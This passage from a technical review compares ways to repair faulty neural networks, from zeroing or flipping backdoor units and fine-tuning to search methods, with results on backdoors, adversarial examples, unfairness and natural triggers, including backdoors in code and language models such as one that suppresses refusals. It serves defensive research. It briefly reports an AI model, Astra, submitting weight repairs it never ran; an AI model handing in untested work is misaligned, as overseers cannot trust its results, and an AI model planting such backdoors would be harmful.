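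Logit-margin repulsion, or LMR, prevents the fine-tuning from restoring the units it removes. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, first identify the attacker's target class by making a copy of the network unlearn clean images and seeing which class it then favours. They train the network to keep that class's score well below the highest other score on clean images of other classes. The penalty for each image is

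max(0, target-class score − highest other score + 3)

If a clean picture of a dog scores 9 for "dog" and 7 for the target class, the network classifies it correctly, but the penalty is still 1. The penalty falls to zero when the gap reaches 3 points, so a trigger has to raise the target class's score further to change the answer. LMR next finds the units in the last hidden layer whose weights to the target class changed most during this training. It sets all of these units' outgoing weights to zero and keeps them there while it fine-tunes the network to recover accuracy on the target class.

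With 1% clean data, LMR lowered the average success rate of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.80% to 0.53%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.55% to 95.03%. In the same comparison, fine-pruning left attack success at 24.64% and clean accuracy at 89.26%. On ImageNet, LMR left attack success at 0.68% and clean accuracy at 82.26%, compared with 11.73% and 76.12% for fine-pruning.

Yang and colleagues also tested LMR on a backdoor that stays inactive until the owner prunes the network to compress it. Pruning half the network raised that backdoor's success rate from 0.40% to 99.99%. When they applied LMR before pruning, the rate was 1.54%. An owner who zeroes units to save memory should therefore recheck the network afterwards.

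Yang and colleagues measured attack success after LMR's own fine-tuning, but not after later training that exposed the network to the backdoor again. The zeroed weights are sure to stay at zero only while whoever trains the network keeps them fixed.

### Fine-tuning a flipped unit

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't force a flipped weight to stay negative. If a backdoor unit doesn't fire on any of the fine-tuning samples, its outgoing weights receive no gradient and the flip stays in place. If the unit also helps classify clean images, the flip causes errors on them, and fine-tuning corrects those errors by moving the weight back.

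The earlier example of the wolf on snow shows how quickly this can happen. After the flip, the unit's outgoing weight is −2 and the slope for it is close to −3, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the first step raises the weight by 0.03. If every step used this one picture and changed only this weight, the network would classify the wolf correctly again after about 100 steps, when the weight reached 0.67. Starting from zero, it would take about 32 steps. Flipping therefore delays the weight's return but does not prevent it. If the same unit also supports a backdoor, raising the weight restores some of the backdoor's strength too.

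A fully zeroed unit is more stable. If its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, its activation is zero, so the outgoing weights receive no gradient. The incoming weights receive none either, because the error signal reaches them through the outgoing weights, which are zero. Flipped units lack this protection because their weights are non-zero on both sides, and TSBD's reset units lack it because some of their weights keep their old values.

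Flipping moves the network further from the backdoored original than zeroing does, and Min and colleagues found that the repair that lasted also moved it further. In the earlier stop-sign example, the network misreads the triggered sign whenever the backdoor unit's outgoing weight is above 1.4. If the weights of the backdoored and zeroed networks are averaged, the result reaches the point of misreading the sign when the backdoored network makes up 70% of the average. With the flipped network in place of the zeroed one, the figure is 85%, but it drops to 40% if localisation has missed the second backdoor unit, which adds 9 to the score for "speed limit".

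The backdoor existence coefficient would not detect this difference. Flipping or zeroing the outgoing weights of units in the last hidden layer leaves the activations up to and including that layer unchanged, so the coefficient for those layers would stay at 1 even if the trigger no longer worked.

AI-Lancet offers flipping and fine-tuning as alternatives, FeatureRE stops after the flip, and FLAIN flips only after training has ended. None of them shows what happens when an owner fine-tunes a flipped unit. The most direct test would be to flip the located units in a backdoored network and then fine-tune it on clean images, once with the flipped weights held fixed and once with them free to change. Both versions, and a matching network that was never poisoned, would then go through Min and colleagues' further-training test.

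Until there are such results, an owner who fine-tunes after flipping should hold the flipped weights fixed, as LMR does with zeroed ones. ULRL's penalty could be a less rigid alternative. If it were applied to a flipped unit's outgoing weights, it would start at its minimum of −1 and rise as the weights moved back toward their old direction. The loss on clean images could still outweigh the penalty if the unit was important to the network's normal function.

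## Ordinary errors: repairing a network that nobody attacked

An ordinary error is harder to repair than a backdoor because it has no trigger to reconstruct, and usually no earlier version of the network classified the image correctly. Researchers have still tried zeroing, freezing, fine-tuning and searching for new weights on networks that nobody attacked. Their results partly support the view that fine-tuning suits inherent defects better than flipping does.

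### Parameter saliency

Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, tried both zeroing and fine-tuning on the mistakes of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They located the responsible units with a measure called parameter saliency. For an image x with true label y, the saliency of unit k is the average size of the loss gradient over the unit's weights:

s_k = average of |∂L(x, y)/∂θᵢ| over the weights θᵢ of unit k

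A large value means that a small change to the unit's weights would change the loss a lot. Units in early layers have large values on almost every image, partly because they detect edges and textures that most pictures contain. Levin and colleagues therefore standardise the measure:

ŝ_k = (s_k − μ_k) / σ_k

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of s_k over the validation images. Suppose an early unit's saliency has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If its saliency on a misclassified image is 0.9, its standardised saliency is 0.5. A late unit with a saliency of only 0.05, a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a standardised saliency of 4, so it ranks higher.

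For each misclassified validation image, Levin and colleagues zeroed the units that were most salient on that image. Zeroing 100 of them lowered the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random units. Restoring the right answer was harder. Zeroing about 30 units worked best, correcting 12% of the images. Each image had its own set of zeroed units, so no single repaired network corrected 12% of the errors.

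The figure may be low partly because saliency ignores direction. A unit can be salient because it supports the wrong class too strongly or because it supports the right class too weakly. In the second case its outgoing weight should grow, so zeroing or flipping that weight makes the error worse. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021), a preprint of the study, also reports that adding a little random noise to the most salient units had similar effects to zeroing them. Evidently, almost any disturbance of the right units can correct some of these errors.

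For fine-tuning, Levin and colleagues took one gradient step on one misclassified image and let only the chosen units change. They repeated this separately for more than 10,000 images. Updating the 150 most salient units, about 0.6% of the total, corrected the image as often as updating the whole network did.

They then tested whether correcting one image also corrected similar errors. For each image, they found the ten misclassified images in a separate test set with the most similar saliency profiles. A step on the salient units corrected more of these neighbours than a step of the same size on random or least salient units, though most neighbours stayed misclassified. Some errors therefore share a cause, and a step based on one example can correct several of them.

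This test could not reveal damage to correct answers, because all the neighbours were images the network already got wrong. The appendices of *Where do Models go Wrong?* acknowledge that targeted tuning introduced new errors, but do not count them. They also show that zeroing the units most salient on a correctly classified image lowers the network's confidence in the right answer.

The nearest neighbours suggest why flipping would be a poor choice. For a beagle misclassified as a basset hound, they included basset hounds misclassified as beagles. Most of these photographs were taken from above or left out the dog's legs, whose length is the main difference between the breeds. If one unit contributes to both errors, its push towards "basset hound" is too strong on some pictures and too weak on others. Reversing its sign can correct the first kind of error only by making the second worse.

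Another case shows how weak the cause of an ordinary error can be. The network labelled a great white shark "killer whale" with 78% confidence, and the most salient units were responding to a seal and a boat. Covering both objects lowered that confidence to 24% and raised "great white shark" from 4% to 44%. When Levin and colleagues pasted the seal and boat onto 40 other shark photographs, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, but by an average of only 3.75%, whereas a backdoor trigger would have changed the network's answer on nearly all of them.

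### How SHARPEN locates and repairs units

SHARPEN, a method from Sun and colleagues, uses Shapley values to locate units. These values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among the players who produced it. A unit's Shapley value is the change in the output when that unit is switched on, averaged over every order in which the units could be switched on.

Shapley's rule can reveal units that a simpler test would miss. Suppose two units each detect the same fault, and the score for the wrong class rises by 10 if at least one is on. Zeroing either one alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would miss both. Under Shapley's rule, the unit added first contributes 10 and the other contributes 0, so each contributes 5 on average over the two possible orders.

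The number of orders grows too quickly to try them all, so Sun and colleagues use an approximation called Deep SHAP. It compares activations with those on a background set of normal images and calculates all the contributions in one backward pass. To narrow the search for units whose contribution differs most between the faulty network and a clean one, the method first ranks whole layers by their average difference and then ranks only the units within the layers that differ most. In one test with a backdoored network, selecting 20 units gave the best balance between removing the fault and keeping accuracy.

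Sun and colleagues also describe a more general comparison between failing and normal inputs, which would suit an inherent defect better, but their worked example is a backdoor.

The repair uses an evolutionary search called CMA-ES:

1. Draw a batch of random changes to the located weights.
2. Apply each change and score the resulting network.
3. Move the next batch towards the changes that scored best, and favour combinations of weights that worked well together.
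4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then keep the best change.

The search minimises a weighted sum of four terms: how much of the fault remains, how much clean accuracy has fallen, how far the activations on failing inputs are from normal ones, and how large the change is. It is not limited to setting weights to zero or negating them. Sun and colleagues do not report how many weights changed sign, which would have been a useful test of flipping.

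### SHARPEN's results on backdoors and adversarial examples

Sun and colleagues compared SHARPEN with several other repairs, including AI-Lancet's flip, I-REPAIR and INNER. I-REPAIR retrains the located units by gradient descent. INNER, from *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), estimates each unit's contribution to the fault with an interpretability technique called a model probe, then optimises the located units. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested INNER on backdoors, adversarial examples and ordinary wrong predictions, and report that other repairs also improved when they used the units it had found.

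The first table gives averages over three backdoor attacks: BadNets, Blended and WaNet. All figures are changes relative to the starting value, so a 50% loss of accuracy would take a network from 86% to 43%. The table leaves out INNER's accuracy on ResNet-18 because one of the published figures would put it above 100%.

| Repair | VGG-13: attack success | VGG-13: clean accuracy | ResNet-18: attack success | ResNet-18: clean accuracy | VGG-16: attack success | VGG-16: clean accuracy |
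|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARPEN (search) | −98.7% | −1.0% | −100.0% | +4.7% | −91.9% | −5.3% |
| INNER (optimisation) | −90.4% | −8.0% | −89.3% | – | −80.5% | −5.1% |
| I-REPAIR (fine-tuning) | −97.9% | −16.6% | −98.7% | −9.6% | −91.0% | −43.7% |
| AI-Lancet (flipping) | −97.4% | −51.3% | −34.0% | −5.0% | −98.1% | −72.4% |

SHARPEN had the best overall balance, though on VGG-16 it lowered accuracy by 11.3% when removing the BadNets backdoor. It raised accuracy on ResNet-18 because the backdoored versions of that network had lost accuracy that the repair could recover. They classified only 86% to 88% of clean traffic signs correctly, compared with 99% for the version without a backdoor.

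Flipping did much worse here than in the FeatureRE tests, where it lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.18 points. After AI-Lancet's flip, the VGG-13 network with the Blended backdoor classified only about 14% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, little better than guessing. The flip must have reversed many units that the network needed. On ResNet-18, flipping often left the backdoor working and raised WaNet's success rate. Sun and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and may not have found the best settings for each. AI-Lancet took an average of 42 minutes for localisation and no measurable time for the repair, while SHARPEN took 80 seconds for both steps.

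An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. Nobody has tampered with the network, so this weakness is closer to an inherent defect than to a planted backdoor. Sun and colleagues collected adversarial examples for two networks, used some for the repair and tested the repaired networks on the rest. CARE, another method in the comparison, also searches for new weights.

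| Repair | VGG-13: adversarial success | VGG-13: clean accuracy | ResNet-18: adversarial success | ResNet-18: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARPEN (search) | −95.0% | −0.7% | −99.8% | −0.4% |
| CARE (search) | −90.1% | −2.1% | −96.2% | −2.0% |
| INNER (optimisation) | −72.2% | −0.1% | −99.5% | −10.2% |
| I-REPAIR (fine-tuning) | −99.9% | −14.4% | −86.2% | −7.9% |
| AI-Lancet (flipping) | −59.5% | −1.3% | −27.9% | −1.9% |

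The test images came from the same collection as the repair images, which had fooled the network before the repair. An attacker could calculate new alterations to fool the repaired network, so these figures probably overstate how well it would resist a new attack.

### Unfairness, and repair by freezing

Sun and colleagues also repaired networks whose answers differed between groups of people. One predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and the other assesses credit applications. They measure unfairness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions P and Q for two groups:

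D(P‖Q) = sum over the possible answers of P × log(P / Q)

If the network predicts a high income for 30% of men and 20% of women, the divergence is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.8), or about 0.028. It would be zero if the two percentages were equal.

The closest competitor was IDNN, a 2024 method that freezes the units it identifies as responsible for the errors. A frozen unit gives the same output for every input. IDNN doesn't retrain any weights. The table again shows relative changes.

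| Network and attribute | Unfairness, IDNN | Accuracy, IDNN | Unfairness, SHARPEN | Accuracy, SHARPEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | −79.4% | −4.4% | −90.8% | −2.4% |
| Income, gender | −72.2% | −4.5% | −57.1% | −0.3% |
| Income, age | −73.2% | −4.9% | −79.1% | −1.5% |
| Credit, gender | −54.8% | −2.7% | −73.8% | −3.1% |
| Credit, age | −62.3% | −3.4% | −89.4% | −2.0% |

IDNN removed an average of 68% of the unfairness with an accuracy loss of 4.0%, while SHARPEN removed 78% with a loss of 1.8%. SHARPEN's search did better overall, but IDNN's results show that freezing can reduce some inherent defects without retraining.

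*Neuron Shapley* (2020) had already reported a similar result. It ranks convolutional filters by their Shapley contribution to accuracy on PPB, a set of face photographs balanced by gender and skin tone, and zeroes those that lower accuracy most. This raised accuracy on PPB to 91.7% without retraining.

Freezing a unit can succeed where zeroing it fails because the unit can be held at a value other than zero. In the earlier example, zeroing the snow unit corrected the husky but made the network misclassify the wolf. Suppose the owner instead freezes the unit at 1.5, its average if half the pictures contain snow. With its outgoing weight of 2, it then adds 3 to "wolf" on every picture. The husky scores 6 for "wolf" against 7 for "husky", and the wolf scores 8 against 7, so the network classifies both correctly. It no longer uses snow to tell them apart, but "wolf" still gets the average boost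 that the unit gave it.

Freezing a unit works when the unit carries information that the network should ignore, which is often the problem in an unfair network. It will not help when the unit has to distinguish inputs better, because freezing can only remove information. To identify a beagle photographed from above, for example, the network needs a more reliable clue to the breed.

### Whether inherent defects suit fine-tuning better than flipping

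The argument for fine-tuning is that the faulty units also support correct answers, and the right new value is rarely the negative of the old one.

The best support for the first part comes from research on unfairness. *FairNeuron* (2022) looks for units where training for accuracy and training for fairness pull the weights in opposite directions. No value of such a unit is best for both, so reversing it to improve fairness is likely to reduce accuracy. *FairNeuron* also finds that the biased paths make up a small part of the network, so a defect can be fairly concentrated and still involve units that the network needs for its normal task.

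Sun and colleagues provide a rough check on how concentrated these faults are. They ran the same search on randomly chosen units instead of the located ones. This removed only 0.5% of a backdoor's success and 0.5% of adversarial success, but 36% of the unfairness by race. In that small network, changing units that localisation would not have picked must have been enough to remove much of the unfairness. The adversarial result suggests that not every fault that no attacker planted is spread widely.

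*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) forces one unit at a time to be active or silent and measures how much the network discriminates. Within a single layer, discrimination fell by 19.6% when one unit was silent and by 17.6% when another was active. The repair for the second unit was therefore to make it fire more, and a rule that flips or zeroes every influential unit would have changed it in the wrong direction.

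The comparison between AI-Lancet and I-REPAIR on adversarial examples is less clear. In both networks, fine-tuning removed far more of the fault than flipping, but it also reduced clean accuracy more. Flipping's accuracy losses were below 2%, so it probably didn't fail mainly by destroying correct answers. Each method also chose its own units, so the difference between them may come from localisation.

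For ordinary misclassification, the preference for fine-tuning over flipping is still based mostly on argument rather than experiment. Levin and colleagues compared zeroing with fine-tuning but did not try flipping. AI-Lancet's tests included general defects, but a fair comparison would require flipping and fine-tuning the same located units, then counting both the errors corrected and the correct answers lost.

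The choice of repair method may still matter for inherent defects, even though AI agents have recently become good at repairing weights directly. In *Bench the Weights* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra repaired deliberately modified networks within 25 minutes and 50 forward passes each. Its average recovery was 96.5% on the 13 image classifiers and 80.0% over all 42 networks. Those networks had correct weights before someone modified them, whereas a network with an inherent defect may never have had them.

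### Overfitting to the failing samples

A repair that learns from a few failing samples can fit those samples without correcting the defect. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues measured this with two networks that relied on an irrelevant patch. One was trained on CIFAR-10 with a logo on half the pictures of one class. The other distinguished benign from malignant skin lesions, and some of the benign photographs happened to contain coloured patches.

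They compared fine-tuning of the last convolutional layer with a repair called rank-one editing. Like AI-Lancet, the edit starts from a failing image and a cleaned copy. It treats a layer as a matrix W that turns an input pattern k into an output Wk. If the patch produces the pattern k*, the edited weights are

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

C records how patterns occur together in the data, and Λ is a list with one number per unit, chosen so that k* now produces the output of the cleaned image. For any other pattern k, the output changes by

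Λ × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k)

This is zero if k is unrelated to k* in the sense measured by C. So although the edit can change every unit in the layer, it does so mainly in response to the patch. A flip changes only a few units, but does so for every input that activates them.

The table shows accuracy on the affected class with and without the patch. A network that ignores the patch should have the same accuracy in both cases.

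| Network and repair | Accuracy without the patch | Accuracy with the patch | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no repair | 94.4% | 100.0% | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on 10 samples | 88.2% | 99.7% | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10, editing with 1 sample | 94.3% | 96.2% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, editing with 20 samples | 94.3% | 94.4% | 0.1 |
| Skin lesions, no repair | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 |
| Skin lesions, fine-tuning on 10 samples | 62.0% | 83.0% | 21.0 |
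| Skin lesions, fine-tuning on 20 samples | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 |
| Skin lesions, editing with 10 samples | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning doubled the gap because the network still recognised nearly every picture with the logo but got worse at recognising the class without it. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so an owner who checked only that would have missed the damage. With the skin lesions, 20 samples halved the gap but lowered accuracy on unpatched images by 8.5 points.

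Fine-tuning on so few samples worked better against a backdoor than against inherent defects. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with 20 cleaned images cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 13.2% and lowered overall accuracy by about two points. Editing with a single image cut the attack success rate to 1.3% with almost no loss of accuracy. The disappointing results on inherent defects therefore come partly from this kind of fine-tuning, which retrained a whole layer without first locating units, and not only from the small sample.

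Yang, Akhtar and colleagues also ran tests on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue. Accuracy on the group of images the network handled worst was 62.9% before repair, 63.1% after fine-tuning on ten samples and 69.2% after editing with ten. Editing left overall accuracy unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered it by 1.2 points.

Including normal samples in the repair helps the network keep its correct answers. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes this approach for a classifier of car images collected by Fujitsu. The repair tool received pictures that the network misclassified, such as partly hidden cars, together with training pictures that it already classified correctly. The researchers searched by hand for settings that would avoid new errors. Such a search can overfit if it uses the same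 pictures that are later used to evaluate the repair.

An owner should therefore hold out some failing samples as well as some normal ones. Levin and colleagues' nearest neighbours would be useful here because they probably share the cause of the error without being copies of the repaired image. If the repair corrects the samples it was made with but none of their neighbours, the network has probably learned those samples rather than the general rule.

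A repair can also do too little, and this failure too shows up only when someone runs the repaired network on new images. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested repairs of dog-breed classifiers that had been fine-tuned on mislabeled photographs. In one set of tests, 22 of the 31 failed repairs had removed only part of the damage. Astra, the AI model that made the repairs, had not run any of the repaired networks before submitting them.

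## Natural backdoors and backdoors that share units with normal work

Two kinds of fault have features of both planted backdoors and inherent defects. A natural backdoor has a trigger, like a planted one, but the network learned it in ordinary training. A planted backdoor can also occupy units that do normal work. Zeroing those units is then a poor repair, as it is for an inherent defect, because it also disrupts the normal work.

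### Triggers in networks that nobody poisoned

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, searched for such weaknesses in 54 ordinary networks from trusted sources: 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 14 text classifiers. They found 315, with at least one in every network, and called them "inherent backdoors". An earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), used the term "natural backdoors".

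A weakness counted as a backdoor if the network was accurate on clean inputs, if one trigger sent most inputs to a chosen class, and if a person would still recognise the original object. An automatic search can't ask a person, so the researchers limited how much the trigger could change the image. For each network F and target class, they looked for the trigger function g that minimised

loss(F(g(x)), target class) + λ × penalty for the size of the change

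Here g(x) is the clean image x with the trigger added. The network's weights stay fixed, and the penalty rises steeply as the change approaches the limit. The researchers accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than a planted trigger of the same type. For most trigger types, the search needed 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 300 for ImageNet.

The table shows attack success in the 20 CIFAR-10 networks for six of the eleven trigger types. A network unaffected by the trigger would score about 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class.

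| Type of trigger | Average | Lowest network | Highest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95% | 99.86% | 100.00% |
| Patch | 88.31% | 75.89% | 95.54% |
| Blended pattern | 86.39% | 61.34% | 99.91% |
| Colour filter | 67.99% | 29.51% | 94.41% |
| Input-aware | 57.73% | 37.46% | 82.08% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 31.50% | 18.90% | 46.38% |

The first row is weak evidence of a fault, because half the picture does come from another image. Warping barely worked, and Tao and colleagues say this is because such distortions don't occur in real photographs. The patches are more worrying. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the target class on 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a text classifier misclassify 90% of film reviews.

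A working trigger therefore doesn't prove that a network was attacked. Three existing scanners for planted backdoors, run on the same clean networks, found up to 65 natural ones, which an owner could easily mistake for signs of poisoning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting backdoors, prefers the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the network.

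### Where natural backdoors come from

Natural backdoors seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues trained three networks on different random selections of 80% of the same data, and trigger patches found on one network worked on the others between 80.9% and 96.3% of the time. Any two selections share many images, so the result doesn't show whether particular images are responsible. Triggers also carried over between architectures, though less reliably. Those found on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small pieces. One found on the transformer worked 80.4% of the time on that network and 72.4% of the time on the ResNet-50. It contained recognisable features of the target class, whereas the ResNet-50 trigger looked like random pixels.

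*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced some natural triggers in language models for programming tasks to individual words. One of the models finds code that matches a written query. Renaming a variable to a trigger containing "filename" moved a piece of code up the results for queries about files, to an average position 31% of the way down the list. Without "filename", the same trigger left the code 41% of the way down. The word was unusually common in training examples that matched such queries, so the model had learned a real regularity but relied on it too much.

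Such a regularity helps the model with normal inputs, so the units behind it are unlikely to be dormant. Chen and colleagues measured how far a trigger moved the activations of CodeBERT, a 12-layer model. A planted trigger moved them by at most 1.1 in the first seven layers, then by 6.7 in the eighth and 7.8 in the last. A natural trigger moved them by 1.0 in the first layer and 2.8 in the last. In plots of the deeper layers, inputs with the planted trigger formed their own cluster, while inputs with the natural trigger stayed mixed with ordinary ones. These differences may be partly because the planted triggers worked almost every time and the natural ones worked much less often.

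### Repairing a natural backdoor

Tao and colleagues applied fine-pruning to the CIFAR-10 networks, keeping the loss of clean accuracy below 2%, and then searched for triggers again. Patch triggers worked as well as before, and triggers that change colour or style were only slightly weaker. ANP, which zeroes sensitive units, and NAD, which retrains the network, did little better. According to the researchers, these repairs remove abnormal behaviour, whereas natural backdoors use features that the network learned from normal data.

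The test was also harder than the usual one for a repaired planted backdoor, which uses the attacker's original trigger. Here the search could find a new trigger that suited the repaired network. A network with its planted backdoor removed would probably fail the same test, because it would still have natural backdoors.

Hardening worked better. It repeatedly searches for triggers that fool the current network and trains the network to classify images correctly despite them. The table shows clean accuracy and the attack success of five types of trigger before and after hardening.

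| Network | Clean accuracy | Patch | Moving patch | Half of another image | Colour filter | Style change (DFST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 93.1% | 95.0% | 75.4% | 100.0% | 47.6% | 89.9% |
| Hardened against patches | 91.0% | 26.9% | 11.5% | 100.0% | 35.9% | 73.3% |
| Hardened against colour and style triggers | 92.0% | 82.1% | 52.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% |

Hardening lowered accuracy by one to two points and protected the network mostly against triggers of the type used in training. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses a different small alteration for each image, was a poor substitute. On ImageNet, it ruled out patches of an acceptable size only at its strongest setting, which lowered clean accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%.

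Chen and colleagues had similar success by fine-tuning on inputs that contained the triggers they had found, which broke the triggers' link to the target answer. In a CodeBERT model used to spot faulty code, attack success fell from 37.7% to 1.9% and accuracy rose from 61.3% to 62.6%. However, they tested the repair with triggers found beforehand and did not search for new ones afterward. They acknowledge that an attacker who found a different trigger could still use it against the repaired model.

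These repairs all retrain the network broadly. Neither group tried flipping units, but the patches still worked after zeroing as many units as a small loss of accuracy allowed, so flipping the same units probably wouldn't do much better. Flipping the units that the triggers do use would probably damage normal recognition.

### A planted backdoor that zeroing could not reach

Riaño, Picek and colleagues met the same difficulty in *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) with a backdoor they had planted themselves. They used spiking neural networks, whose units add up their input over time and send a pulse when the total passes a threshold. The backdoor was clean-label, meaning every poisoned training sample kept its correct label. Across three datasets and two architectures, the strongest version worked between 84% and 100% of the time.

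To remove it, they ranked the units in the last spiking layer before the output by how often they fired on 2,000 clean samples. They zeroed about 1% of the layer at a time, starting with the units that fired least, and stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by four points. The table shows the average over three training runs, with the standard error of the change in attack success.

| Dataset | Architecture | Drop in clean accuracy (points) | Drop in attack success (points) |
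|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST (digits) | Convolutional | 4 | 0 |
| N-MNIST (digits) | Transformer | 4 | 0 |
| DVS-Gesture (hand gestures) | Convolutional | 5 | 25 ± 14 |
| DVS-Gesture (hand gestures) | Transformer | 5 | 0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS (objects) | Convolutional | 4 | 12 ± 11 |
| CIFAR10-DVS (objects) | Transformer | 4 | 28 ± 27 |

Attack success did not change in three settings and fell by at most 28 points in the others. With errors this large, even those drops may come from one or two unusual runs.

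Riaño and colleagues argue that the attacker changed only the data, so the network had to learn the trigger with neurons that clean samples already used. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack in *BadNets* also changed only the data and still produced dormant units. The correct labels may matter more. Each poisoned sample was a genuine example of the target class, so the units that recognise that class could fire on it and help learn the trigger. But nobody measured this sharing directly. The ranking may have missed the backdoor's units, as the same criterion usually did in BDefects4NN, or the backdoor may have relied on earlier layers.

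The researchers ran only the zeroing stage of fine-pruning. They expect that the next stage, fine-tuning on clean data, would have restored accuracy without removing the backdoor. But if they are right about the shared neurons, fine-tuning should have had a fair chance of removing it, as it did with the working units in BDefects4NN.

### Object detectors

Clean fine-tuning doesn't always succeed, even in networks where zeroing does heavy damage. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tested several repairs on object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. Some of the backdoors made the detector misname a marked object, and others made it miss the object.

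As the researchers zeroed more of each detector, the success rate of the false-name attacks fell below 50% only after more than 50% to 70% had been pruned, depending on the detector. By then the detector performed very badly on clean pictures, and it named no more of the marked objects correctly than before. The disappearance attacks succeeded more often with every increase in pruning, because a failing detector misses objects whether or not they carry a trigger, and each miss counts as a success for the attacker.

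Their own repair, adversarial fine-tuning, needs clean pictures but no trigger:

1. Choose an object that the detector already recognises.
2. Search for a slight change to the pixels in its box that makes the detector either misname the object or lose it, favouring whichever is easier.
3. Train the detector on the original and altered pictures with the correct labels, pushing the true class's score above the detection threshold and the other scores below it.

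The table compares medians on everyday photographs (Pascal VOC) and traffic signs (MTSD), with about 5% of the clean training data. "Correctly named" is the share of marked objects that the detector found and named correctly under the false-name attacks. "Clean performance" is relative to the detector before repair, so a value above 100% is an improvement.

| Repair | VOC: attack success | VOC: correctly named | VOC: clean performance | MTSD: attack success | MTSD: correctly named | MTSD: clean performance |
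|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 96.7% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 87.0% | 13.2% | 101.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 94.5% | 9.8% | 98.1% | 72.2% | 35.9% | 105.3% |
| Zeroing, then fine-tuning | 94.7% | 9.2% | 97.2% | 74.7% | 34.8% | 106.6% |
| FT-SAM | 94.8% | 15.6% | 99.5% | 65.3% | 42.7% | 93.1% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 16.3% | 67.6% | 90.0% | 3.7% | 86.1% | 90.5% |

Adversarial fine-tuning was far more effective, but it reduced clean performance by about a tenth. It worked less well against disappearance attacks, where median attack success was 37.9% on the photographs and 25.1% on the traffic signs. With a quarter of the clean data, overall attack success rose to 26.9% and 10.8%.

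The difference probably arose because clean pictures again produced only small gradients, while the altered pictures caused errors like those the trigger causes, which training could correct. The researchers retrained the part of the detector that produces boxes and names without first locating faulty units, so this was not unit fine-tuning. But the result suggests that an owner who fine-tunes shared units should include inputs that cause the fault or similar errors.

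### Measuring the overlap before repair

The choice between flipping and fine-tuning depends more on how much the faulty and normal behaviour share units than on whether an attacker caused the fault. This overlap can differ even between planted backdoors in language models. In *ToxScreen* (2026), pruning disabled a backdoor that suppresses refusals before doing comparable harm to general ability. For a backdoor that alters sentiment, pruning reduced attack success from 46% to about 26% but also lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 0.58 to about 0.44.

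An owner can estimate the overlap without knowing where the fault came from, which is useful when the only evidence is a single failure. The simplest way is to zero the suspect units in a copy of the network, then test the copy on clean inputs and on inputs that produce the fault. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units in the same layers provides a baseline.

| Fault after zeroing | Clean accuracy after zeroing | Likely explanation | Next step |
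|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly gone | Almost unchanged | The fault has units of its own | Keep the units at zero, or flip them if some of the fault remains |
| Mostly gone | Much lower | The fault shares units with normal work | Restore the units and fine-tune them on both faulty and normal inputs |
| Still there | Almost unchanged | Localisation missed the important units | Locate the units again |
| Still there | Much lower | The units matter to normal work, and the fault also uses others | Restore the units and retrain more of the network |

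Suppose that zeroing 20 suspect units lowers attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 92% to 91%, and that zeroing 20 random units also lowers clean accuracy by one point. The suspect units do no more normal work than random ones, so zeroing them is a reasonable repair. If clean accuracy fell to 70% instead, the backdoor and normal work would share too much of those units for zeroing or flipping to be suitable. Both kinds of result occurred in BDefects4NN, where zeroing the true backdoor units lowered clean accuracy more when the backdoor was larger.

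The drop in clean accuracy after zeroing a backdoor's units can understate how much those units contribute to normal work. If two units do the same normal job, zeroing one may not lower accuracy because the other still does it. Accuracy also changes only when an answer changes, so zeroing may shrink the right class's lead without lowering accuracy. Flipping has twice the effect of zeroing and may then make the answer wrong. An owner who intends to flip units should therefore test the flip itself on the copy of the network. This test needs no extra data.

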